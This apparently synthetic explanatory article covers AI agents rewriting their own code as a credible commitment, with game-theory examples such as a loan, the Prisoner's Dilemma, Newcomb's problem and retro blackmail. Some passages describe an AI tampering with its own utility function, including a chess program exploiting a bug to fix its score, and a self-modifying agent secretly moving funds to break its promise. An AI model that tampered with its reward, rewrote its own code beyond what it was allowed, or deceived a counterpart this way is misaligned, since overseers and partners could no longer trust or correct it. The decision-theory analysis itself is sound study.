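# Self-Modification as Commitment: Agents That Rewrite Their Code and Prove What the New Code Will Do

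## What it means for a program to bind itself

Self-modification as commitment is a way for a computer program to make a promise that another party has reason to believe. The program rewrites the part of itself that makes its decisions and provides a formal proof that the new version will keep the promise. The method draws on game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), mathematical logic, and program verification (proving facts about code). In game theory, a commitment is a step taken now that removes a later choice or attaches a penalty to it. Thomas Schelling, the economist who gave the classic account of commitment, wrote about people and states, which mostly lack a program's ability to change how it will decide.

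### The loan

Suppose one agent, the promiser, has a project and no money. Another agent, the counterpart, has 4 units it could lend. The promiser can turn the 4 into 10, and it promises to pay back 6 when the project ends. The two will meet only once, no court will enforce the debt, and nobody else will learn whether the promiser repaid it. Each agent cares only about its own gain.

| Outcome | Promiser | Counterpart |
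|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 0 |
| Loan, 6 repaid | 4 | 2 |
| Loan, money kept | 10 | −4 |

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction, which means starting at the last move. The promiser moves last. By then it holds 10 and can either repay the loan and be left with 4 or keep all 10, so it keeps all 10. The counterpart can work this out before lending. It would lose 4 by lending and stay at 0 by refusing, so it refuses. Both end up with nothing, although a repaid loan would have left both better off.

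A promiser that makes each decision when it comes up, by comparing payoffs, may fully expect to repay at the time of asking. That intention doesn't help much, because the promiser will still have to compare 4 with 10 later. The forum post *Believable Promises* asks, for AI systems in general, how much it is worth to be able to commit believably to a later act that will bring no benefit when the time comes.

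The proposed remedy is for the promiser to change its own decision procedure before it asks for the money. The new procedure sends 6 to the counterpart once the project is over, without comparing payoffs at that point. The promiser then shows the counterpart the new code and a proof that it repays. If the counterpart accepts the proof, it expects 2 from lending and 0 from refusing, so it lends. The promiser ends with 4 instead of 0. It gives up the chance of getting 10, but a counterpart that could reason would not have lent to it without the change.

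An agent can gain by removing some of its own options. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) treats this as a puzzle, since extra options do not generally hurt a player, and explains that removing options can change what the other side does, provided the other side can verify the removal. Its example is disarmament, where two parties take turns removing options and each waits to see the other's step completed before taking its own. In the loan, only the promiser has something to remove.

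For the remedy to work, four things must hold:

1. The new code repays.
2. Nobody, the promiser included, can later change the code so that it does otherwise.
3. The counterpart can check both of these facts.
4. The code that the counterpart checked is the code that really runs.

A program can contain code that keeps a promise without being bound to keep it. For example, the promiser might add one clause to its program: "If the loan came in and the project is over, send 6 to the counterpart; in every other situation, decide as before." The clause is correct, but the old procedure still runs throughout the project and can rewrite the program. The day before the debt is due, it compares keeping 10 with keeping 4 and deletes the clause. It could also leave the clause in place and move the money elsewhere, so that the clause runs on an empty account. A promise to repay therefore also has to cover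 what the program may do with its money and its code in the meantime.

Checking the code also has a cost. The counterpart stands to gain 2, so if checking costs it more than 2, it will refuse as before, unless the promiser covers part of the cost out of its own 4.

### Programs, successors and specifications

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Its source code is the text of those instructions, in a form that people and other programs can read. For an agent, it makes sense to count everything stored that steers its decisions as part of the program. In a neural network, this includes the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Demski's *Understanding Trust* lists both source code and neural weights as things that a powerful AI system might come to modify in itself.

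Because source code is text, an agent can edit a copy of its own code, compile it (translate it into machine instructions) and start the new version, as human programmers do. It is usually clearer to think of self-modification as involving two programs, rather than one that changes while it runs. The promiser writes a new program, its successor, gives it control of the accounts and the machine, and stops.

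Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build their formal model along these lines. An action in the model includes both what the agent does to the outside world and the agent's resulting internal state. Rewriting oneself is then an action like moving a robot's arm, and leaving the code untouched amounts to choosing an identical successor. The forum post *Seeking Collaborators* describes self-modification as the case in which "predecessor" and "successor" are the same agent at different times, and it connects this with the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. The loan involves both kinds of trust, since the promiser has to trust its successor with the project and the counterpart has to trust that successor to repay the debt.

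A promiser could keep most of its program and add one simple, readable routine that governs the loan and lapses once the debt is paid. It would lose less ability this way than by making its whole program readable to a stranger. But the routine gives the counterpart very little assurance if the rest of the program is free to delete it. Demski argues that a desirable property will not generally survive self-modification in isolation, because the argument that it survives rests on other properties of the agent, which must also survive.

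Before anyone can prove that the successor keeps the promise, someone has to write the promise down as an exact property of a program's behaviour, called the specification. "The promiser will repay" is too loose. A better version is "on every run in which the program receives 4 from the counterpart, it transfers 6 to the counterpart's account by the agreed date, whatever other inputs arrive in between." The words "on every run" rule out a successor that repays in a thousand test runs but not in the next. But a program that sends 6 on the agreed date and takes it back the day after would still satisfy this version. A proof covers only what the specification states, so the counterpart should read the specification at least as carefully as the proof.

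### Proofs

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for writing proofs. Common choices are Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers, and ZFC set theory, the usual foundation for most of mathematics. Axioms about numbers can apply to a program that repays a loan because the program is a text, a text can be coded as a number, and each step of a computation then becomes a relation between numbers. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) rely on this in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, where they treat agents as formulas of arithmetic. "This program transfers 6 whenever it has received 4" becomes a statement that Peano arithmetic may be able to prove.

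A proof in such a system is a list of lines. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the statement to be proved. A proof checker is a program that reads such a list and decides whether every line meets this condition. The check is mechanical, so the checker rejects a proof that skips a step, even one that a mathematician would fill in without noticing. The checker always finishes, because the list is finite and each line takes a finite amount of work.

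Finding a proof is harder than checking one. The crudest method is to generate every possible text up to some length and run the checker on each. In the discussion under *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, its author guessed that the proof needed there would be about 10,000 long, which would mean trying 2 to the power 10,000 candidates, a number with about 3,000 digits. Another participant estimated that blind search could find proofs of length 50 or so on a home computer, 100 with a worldwide network of machines, and 500 with a computer the size of the universe. These are all forum guesses, but the gap between 10,000 and the other lengths is so wide that the exact values hardly matter.

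In the loan, this difference favours the counterpart, who only has to check the proof and can use it without trusting the promiser. The promiser, who wants the money, has to find the proof, but it also writes the successor and can choose code that is easy to prove things about. Fallenstein and Soares divide the work the same way inside a single agent. One component, which may be clever and which the agent does not fully trust, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the check fails.

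If the promiser's code is very simple, it can hand over the source and leave the counterpart to work out what the code will do. In general, the counterpart may be unable to do this, because by Rice's theorem no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has some given property of behaviour. A commenter on *Reformalizing PD*, a 2009 LessWrong post about programs that read each other, concluded that an agent should supply a way of proving the relevant properties along with its code.

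Even a valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. An inconsistent system, which proves some statement and its opposite, can prove every statement, so the checker would accept proofs of both "the successor repays" and "the successor keeps the money". When LaVictoire and colleagues show that no opponent can exploit their agents, they explicitly assume that Peano arithmetic is sound, which few mathematicians doubt. An agent that itself reasons inside a proof system is in a more difficult position, because Löb's theorem (1955) limits how far such a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

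Even with a sound system and a valid proof, the counterpart has learned only about the text of a program, not whether the machine is running it. An answer under *How could AIs see each other's source code* points out that one has to learn this by observation, for instance by reading out the machine's memory and reconstructing the program from it. One commenter on *Reformalizing PD* objected that reading the other side's code is useless unless a trusted third party guarantees that this code will run. Another noted that the same machine instruction could mean "continue if equal" on one agent's processor and "continue if not equal" on the other's, so that even an honest exchange of code would mislead. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, though a natural one for reasoning about source code. Logic is therefore mostly suited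 to the first three requirements, but not to the fourth.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the literature on programs that read each other uses a different example from the loan. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor invites each to confess. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice) and confessing as defecting. With simple numbers for the payoffs, the row player's first, the game looks like this:

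| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. "One-shot" means they play once, so neither can punish a defection in a later round.

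An unconditional promise works for the loan because the counterpart moves first and the promise gives it a reason to do so. The same kind of promise fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player rewrites itself to always cooperate and proves it, the other player knows it faces a cooperator and gets 3 by defecting. Since both players are tempted to defect, a useful promise has to be conditional, such as "I cooperate if you do". What the promise commits a player to then depends on the other player's program, which may contain a similar promise that depends on the first player's program.

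Standard game theory rules out this possibility by assumption. *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dai, 2009) states the assumption explicitly: players cannot convince each other, or cannot do so without giving up too much, that each will cooperate if and only if the other does. Dai thought this was probably false for some kinds of agent when the gains are large enough. A reader suggested that a long record of cooperation could serve in place of source code. Dai answered that a record does not show why the agent cooperated. The agent might be the kind that cooperates with others like it, or it might be pretending to be that kind until it plays a game whose outcome will stay private. The loan is such a game, because nobody else hears about it.

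### Where the idea comes from

The idea that players might read each other's programs is older than these forum discussions, and LaVictoire and colleagues trace it to the 1980s. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory and Howard wrote his in BASIC. Ken Binmore suggested in 1987 that a game between machines could begin with an exchange of the numbers that encode them, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave the subject its usual name, program equilibrium, which refers to a set of programs where no player can gain by being the only one to switch. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld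 explains that a submitted program may examine whether the opponent's code looks cooperative. The rules also allow a program that cooperates if the fifth character of that code is an "a", though nobody has a reason to submit one.

In 2009 and 2010, writers on the LessWrong forum asked how highly capable AI systems would deal with each other, assuming that such systems could alter themselves. They suggested, almost in passing, that an agent that could prove from its own source code that its promises were binding, and that it could not change them, might have an advantage in negotiation over an agent that could not. They disagreed about whether keeping such a promise would still be a decision. One thought the agent would experience it much as people experience a reflex.

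Dai had earlier asked on a mailing list how one superintelligence could prove its source code to another, and he quoted a reply from Tim Freeman in which the successor is literally a new agent. To prove its code to agent B, agent A agrees to be replaced. A and B supervise the construction of the replacement together, so both see which code goes into it. A then transfers all its resources to the new agent and shuts down. Dai worried that this method might take too many resources to be practical, even for superintelligences, unless the stakes were high.

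Freeman's procedure addresses a problem that the program-equilibrium literature did not need to address. The rules of a program game guarantee that the submitted program is the one that runs and that nobody changes it afterwards, so two of the loan's four requirements hold by stipulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that the program-equilibrium approach also avoids the question of how the agent itself should reason, because the designers who submit the programs make the rational choice. The promiser in the loan has no designer to make that choice when it needs the money. It is already running, and its old procedure, which would keep the 10, has to approve the rewrite.

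## What a binding promise is worth

The promiser's old procedure evaluates a rewrite by comparing payoffs, and the rewrite's payoff depends on what the promiser binds itself to do. Some commitments secure a loan or deter a competitor, while others only make the promiser easy to exploit.

### How fewer options can raise a payoff

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains the effect with the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will not go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer profits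 from the bet even though it makes him worse off at every price above $16,000 and doesn't improve his payoff at any price.

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gave the idea a general form, in which a player commits by visibly and irreversibly reducing some of its own payoffs.

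An ordinary commitment, in Schelling's terms, fixes what a player will do whatever the other player does, which amounts to moving first. A threat fixes a response that the player would rather not carry out when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway. A promise also fixes a response that the player will later be tempted to avoid, but one that the other side wants. Schelling writes that a deal needs a promise whenever one party's final act is outside the other's control and that party would gain by cheating, as in the loan.

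Threats and promises are hard to separate. A government's threat to hunt spies relentlessly gives them a reason to come forward only if it also promises immunity to those who do. Schelling concluded that the two words name different aspects of one tactic. Code makes this easy to see, because a successor contains a whole set of responses, which may include both rewards and punishments for the other party.

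### The program as a first move

We can model rewriting by adding a stage before the original game. The promiser picks a program, the counterpart sees which one, and the program then plays the original game for the promiser. The options should include the old program, which compares payoffs at each step, so that the promiser can choose not to bind itself. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) include this freedom in their general model of commitment devices. They call a set of devices "voluntary" if it lets each player play the original game uncommitted.

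The standard solution for a game with stages is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which every player's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Backward induction finds it in games as small as the ones here. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, reports that Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling's questions about commitment were important and that the game theory of the day had assumed them away.

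Suppose the promiser in the loan example can choose a program that repays 6, a program that keeps the money, or its old program. The counterpart lends only if it sees the program that repays, so the promiser chooses it. The subgame-perfect outcome moves from (0, 0) to (4, 2), even though the money and the project are the same.

This assumes that the counterpart is certain. If it instead thinks the promiser will repay with probability *p*, lending is worth 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is greater than 2/3. Even a promiser that has rewritten itself to repay gets nothing if the counterpart puts the chance at 60 percent.

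The promiser can make up for some doubt by offering to repay more. If it promises to repay an amount *r*, the counterpart lends when *p* is greater than 4/*r*. That threshold is 1/2 for a repayment of 8 and 2/5 for the full 10, so if *p* is below 2/5, no promise will get the loan. A counterpart that is certain of repayment would lend for anything over 4. If the promiser is sure to repay but the counterpart puts the chance at just over 2/3, the promiser has to offer 6. A convincing proof would let it offer slightly more than 4, so the proof is worth almost 2 to it.

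So the promise also determines how the two divide the project's profit of 6, much as the bet determines the price of the house. The counterpart could likewise bind itself to lend only in return for 9.99. If both bind themselves this way, there may be no deal.

Schelling added a commitment stage to a game in which each player has two choices. The player who moves second gets 2 without a commitment and 5 if it can first commit to one of its choices. Adding this stage expands the table of complete plans from 2 rows and 2 columns to 12 rows and 8 columns. For a game with three choices on each side and an extra chance for each player to commit, he put the number of columns at more than a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Reasoning stage by stage is easier than using such a table. He also warned that the table hides the order of moves and the means of enforcement, which a student of commitment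 wants to see.

### Keeping a competitor out

A binding program can also hurt the other side. Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm is considering entering. If the second firm enters, the incumbent can share the market (accommodate) or start a price war.

| Outcome | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 5 | 0 |
| Entry, accommodation | 2 | 2 |
| Entry, price war | 0 | −1 |

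Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant foresees this and enters, and each firm gets 2. If the incumbent announced that it would fight and the entrant believed it, the entrant would stay out. Neither firm could then gain by changing its plan alone, since planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff when nobody enters. This pair of plans is therefore a Nash equilibrium, the most basic solution concept in game theory. But it is not subgame-perfect, because the incumbent would not fight if the entrant came in.

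If the incumbent installs a program that starts a price war whenever anyone enters, and the entrant sees it, the entrant compares −1 from entering with 0 from staying out, and stays out. The incumbent gets 5 without having to fight.

The entrant stays out only if it thinks a price war is more likely than 2/3, coincidentally the same threshold as in the loan. But disbelief hurts the incumbent more than it hurts the promiser in the loan. A lender that doubts the code refuses to lend, leaving the promiser with 0, as it would have had without the rewrite. If the entrant doubts the code and enters, the program starts the war and the incumbent gets 0 instead of 2. With these payoffs, the incumbent should bind itself only if it expects the program to keep the entrant out more than 40 percent of the time.

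The entrant may also have reason not to read a competitor's source code. Schelling points out that a person can deter a threat by being visibly unable to receive it, as long as this is clear before the other side commits itself. A firm known never to read its competitors' code would have this protection. A lender has no use for such protection, because it gains from learning that the promise is real.

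A commitment to a quantity works similarly. Economists call this case Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in the 1930s. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If one firm produces *q*, the other earns most by producing (12 − *q*)/2. When both choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

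If one firm can commit to an output first, it knows the other will respond with (12 − *q*)/2, where *q* is now the leader's output. The price is then (12 − *q*)/2 and the leader's profit is *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is highest when *q* is 6. The follower produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. Customers pay less than before, so the leader's gain of 2 comes entirely at the expense of the follower, which loses 7.

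The leader gains only if it can't go back on its choice. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would do better to cut its own output to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and its profit to 20.25. A follower that expected the cut would not have held back to 3.

A program that can observe the follower's output and respond to it could take much more. It might produce 6 if the follower produces next to nothing, and otherwise produce 12, which drives the price to zero. The follower then does best by accepting a tiny profit, and the leader earns nearly the 36 a monopolist would earn. Schelling's general rule is that a player who can bind itself to any set of responses can get its best outcome among those that give the other player at least that player's security level, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever anyone else does. In the loan, the counterpart's security level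 is 0, so a promiser who is fully believed only has to offer slightly more than 4.

### When an unconditional promise is worthless

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate is worse than no promise, because the agent that makes it earns 0 instead of the 1 its old program would have earned.

Schelling compares a Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar game in which only one player is tempted to defect. In the second game, an unconditional promise from the tempted player is enough, since the other will cooperate once it is safe. The loan has this structure, because the counterpart has nothing to gain by cheating a promiser that is sure to repay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player is tempted too, so the promise must also give that player a reason not to defect.

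If the players move in turn, one conditional promise is enough, and it has to come from the player who moves second. Suppose this player installs a program that cooperates if the first player cooperated and defects otherwise. The first player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates and both get 2.

If two programs move at the same time, neither can respond to the other's move. Kalai and colleagues illustrate one way round this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, and the lawyers then cooperate. A spouse who cooperates without hiring a lawyer loses, because the other side's flexible lawyer is aggressive. The flexible lawyer can't yet see what the other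 side will do, so it responds to what the other side has committed to. Programs can do the same by making their promises depend on the other player's code.

### Rewriting compared with other ways to commit

Most commitments between people and firms can be broken, but only at a penalty, which has to be greater than the gain from breaking them. This gain is 6 in the loan, 2 in the market-entry game, 2.25 for the quantity leader and 1 for the second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rewrite needs no penalty, because the successor doesn't compare keeping the commitment with breaking it.

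| Device | What enforces it | Who can check it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A court or other authority, through penalties | The parties, and the court if a breach leaves evidence | The parties, by agreement |
| Sunk cost | The changed costs themselves | Anyone who can inspect the asset | Whoever can resell or replace the asset |
| Delegate | The delegate's instructions or its own interests | Anyone who can see those instructions or interests | The principal, if it can still reach the delegate |
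| Reputation | The loss of later deals | An audience that sees both the promise and the result | The promiser, if it accepts the loss |
| Rewriting | The successor's code | Anyone who can check the proof and knows that this code runs | Nobody, unless the code or access to the machine allows it |

A contract would easily solve the loan problem if a court could collect more than 6 from a promiser that defaulted. But the loan has no court, and a promiser with no money couldn't leave a deposit of that size with a third party. Schelling remarks that a company nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, even though people think of being sued as a misfortune. A contract with a third party can also be undone, because the seller of the house can pay the person who took the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling suggests making the bet with many people, so that reaching them all would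 cost too much.

Contracts also have to refer to things that somebody can observe afterwards. Schelling's examples of promises that fail this test include a teacher's agreement to keep politics out of the classroom and a country's agreement to stimulate its exports "as much as possible". A proof about code has an advantage over a contract because it covers what the program will do even in situations that nobody will observe. But "as much as possible" would be no easier to write into a specification than into a contract.

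Sunk costs bind by changing what is worth doing later. Suppose the incumbent builds a spare factory for 2.5, and the factory pays for itself in a price war but otherwise stands idle. Fighting still leaves the incumbent with 0, while accommodation now leaves it with −0.5, so it would fight. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent ends with 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would have had without the factory but half of what the binding program earned. With these payoffs, the factory must cost more than 2 to make the threat to fight credible and less than 3 to be worth building.

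Rewriting most closely resembles delegation. Schelling describes a messenger who carries an offer too far away to receive new instructions before time runs out, and an insurance company that can threaten to sue more believably than a private driver because it has a reputation to keep up for later accidents. The successor is like the messenger, except that its sender no longer exists and so can't call it back. This is an advantage only if the successor can't give itself new instructions.

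Reputation helps only if future partners can see whether a promise was kept, and the loan has no such observers. For isolated deals, Schelling suggests splitting the exchange into small parts. If two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, they can give in small alternating instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment. But the loan can't be split if the project needs all 4 at the start, and even in a deal that can be split, whoever pays last has no later instalment to lose by defaulting.

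In a footnote, Schelling calls it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They use whatever is at hand, and burning a bridge can commit an army to stand its ground but can't commit a borrower to repay. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AI systems might do better, and judges each method partly by the range of promises it can support. Rewriting code does much better than other methods by this measure, because a program can contain any response that somebody can specify.

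The post is also much less hopeful about readable code when it considers whether a method depends on one particular way of building AI. It argues that systems produced by large-scale training may remain about as opaque to each other as human brains. It adds that even an agent that has made itself fully readable may have secretly changed its surroundings beforehand. For instance, the promiser could have arranged for someone else to empty the account before the debt falls due.

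A rewrite that nobody can undo can leave both parties worse off. If the project runs late, both may prefer repayment a month after the agreed date, and a contract would let them agree to that. The promiser can allow the same flexibility by including a clause in its successor that lets the counterpart postpone or cancel the debt. This does not weaken the promise, because only the party it protects can relax it. The same clause would make a threat ineffective. Once the entrant is in the market, both firms prefer accommodation to a price war, so an entrant that could call off the war would do so, and knowing this, it would enter.

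## Whether a rational agent would rewrite its own decision procedure

The promiser uses its old decision procedure to judge whether a rewrite is worthwhile, so the answer depends on what counts as an effect of its choice under that procedure. A decision theory is a rule for comparing acts. Under the standard one, causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences and holds fixed everything the act cannot influence.

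### Rewriting as an ordinary act

The simplest view is that rewriting its own code is an act like any other, which an agent can choose for its effects. Installing a readable successor that repays causes the counterpart to lend, much as leaving a deposit would, and raises the promiser's payoff from 0 to 4. A causal agent therefore rewrites itself, but it has to do so before the loan is made. Once the promiser holds the 10, a rewrite that sends 6 away would only lose it 6.

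A theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, an agent chooses both an action and the policy that will choose its next action at every step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In a variant, the agent chooses a new utility function, the measure it uses to score outcomes. Whether and how the agent modifies itself depends on how it values the future.

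| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects future actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Installs a function that gives every outcome the top score |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent to rewriting and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it installs | Makes only rewrites that cost it nothing by its current function |

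Their example of the hedonistic kind is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to keep its own score at 1, whatever happens on the board. A realistic chess program would not use the bug, because it can foresee that doing so would make its later self play worse.

The promiser is a realistic agent, yet it gains 4 by installing a program that gives money away. The theorem does not cover this case, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes next may depend on its actions in the world but not on its rewrites. They call this mainly a technical assumption. Under it, the counterpart would lend with the same probability *q* whichever successor the promiser installs. A successor that repays would then be worth 4*q* and one that keeps the money 10*q*, so the promiser would have no reason to bind itself. If the counterpart can read the successor, *q*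 is 1 for the one that repays and 0 for the one that keeps the money, so they are worth 4 and 0.

The assumption still holds if the agent sends its counterpart a copy of its code, because sending the copy is an action in the world, and in this model an agent can send one program and install another. The theorem therefore describes agents whose real code nobody else sees.

### Newcomb's problem

The loan is easy for a causal agent because it rewrites its code before the code is read. Decision theorists study cases with harder timing using a puzzle named for the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes a being that has, as far as anyone knows, never predicted a person's choice wrongly. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The being has already put $1,000,000 in the closed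 box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

Suppose the being is right 99 percent of the time. People who take one box then get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the closed box is already full or empty. If *p* is the probability that it is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so a causal agent takes both.

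*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that shows the causal reasoning clearly. On Monday a psychologist offers you $1,000. He tells you that last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing on Monday can't change what he deposited on Friday.

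Evidential decision theory, the main rival, tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so an evidential agent takes one. It loses this advantage if both boxes are open. Once it can see the million, its own choice is no longer news about the contents, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the second box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the expected winnings of either kind of agent at $11,000, rising to $990,010 if the agent can bind itself beforehand to take one box whenever the second is full. (The last $10 comes from the 1 percent of cases in which the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, so that the agent takes both and gets $1,000.)

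The loan resembles the version with open boxes. When the promiser decides whether to send back 6, it already holds the 10 and knows that the counterpart has lent, so an evidential promiser would keep the money, just as a causal one would. A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in the forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, is an even closer match. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to the city only if he predicts that the traveller, once safe, will withdraw $1,000 and hand it over.

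### What a causal agent turns itself into

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself at time *t* and expects to face the original problem, with the closed box, later. It compares possible successors by what installing each would cause.

If the predictor will read the agent's code after *t*, the agent's choice of successor helps cause the prediction. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, a successor that takes one box gets $990,000 on average and a successor that takes both gets $11,000, so the agent writes a successor that takes one box.

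If the predictor read the old code before *t*, it may have worked out which successor that code would write, but nothing the agent writes at *t* can change the prediction. Whatever the probability *p* that the closed box is full, a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one that takes only the closed box. So when the prediction was made from the old code before *t*, the agent writes a successor that takes both boxes.

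An agent that expects both kinds of prediction will therefore write a successor whose choices depend on when the predictor got its information. Forum writers call this successor "Son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any agents the successor builds will keep the same cut-off date, the moment the original agent first wrote the code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, state the general rule that the successor will always do whatever causal reasoning at *t*, the time of the rewrite, would have judged best.

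Soares and Fallenstein show that timing matters, using the example of an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it leaves its code alone, because it can no longer affect the other agent, and defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. Both copies reason this way and get 1. The agent's preferences and the game are the same in both cases.

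The loan changes in the same way if the counterpart decides by studying a copy of last month's code and never looks at the successor. A causal promiser then treats the decision to lend as settled, with some probability *p* of being favourable. It expects 10*p* from keeping the money and 4*p* from repaying, so it doesn't bind itself. The counterpart can work this out from the old code and doesn't lend.

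### Retro blackmail

An agent with this weakness can lose money it already has. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and can use it to predict what the system will do. The researcher also has a computer virus that would cost the system and the researcher $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only when confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

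It would clearly do well to install a patch that makes it refuse to pay. The researcher could deduce from the original code that the system would patch itself, and would keep the virus back. But a causal agent reckons like this, in millions of dollars:

| | The researcher predicts refusal, so no virus | The researcher predicts payment, so virus |
|---|---|---|
| **Install the patch** | 0 | −150 |
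| **Don't install it** | 0 | −100 |

The agent believes its choice can't change which column it is in, because the researcher's prediction comes from a separate copy. The patch never helps and might cost an extra $50 million, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the $100 million. An agent certain of the right-hand column would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being patched, since losing $149 million is better than losing $150 million.

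An earlier chance to rewrite would not have helped, because the researcher works from the original code. The copy used in the prediction is therefore causally separate from the running system throughout the system's existence. Son of CDT inherits both this problem and the cut-off date. If the researcher instead read the patched code, a causal agent would patch itself.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues in a footnote that people hardly face this difficulty, because no one has predicted a person's earlier self accurately enough for it to matter. Programs are more exposed to it, since anyone who keeps an old copy can run it again.

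### Agents that would have repaid anyway

Wei Dai proposed a different kind of agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Informally, an updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it is in. Demski illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Someone who has just seen heads has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, though, being a person who pays has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an updateless agent pays.

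The forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives an argument that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser should accept an offer today to become an agent that pays tomorrow. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a more general version, in which an agent that can't foresee every such problem makes a single commitment to act in each one as it would have wanted to commit to acting. An updateless agent doesn't need to make this commitment, because it decides this way from the start.

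In the loan example, an updateless promiser compares two policies, keeping the money and repaying it. If the counterpart can tell which policy the promiser has, keeping the money is worth 0 and repaying is worth 4. So the promiser repays when the time comes, without having rewritten its program.

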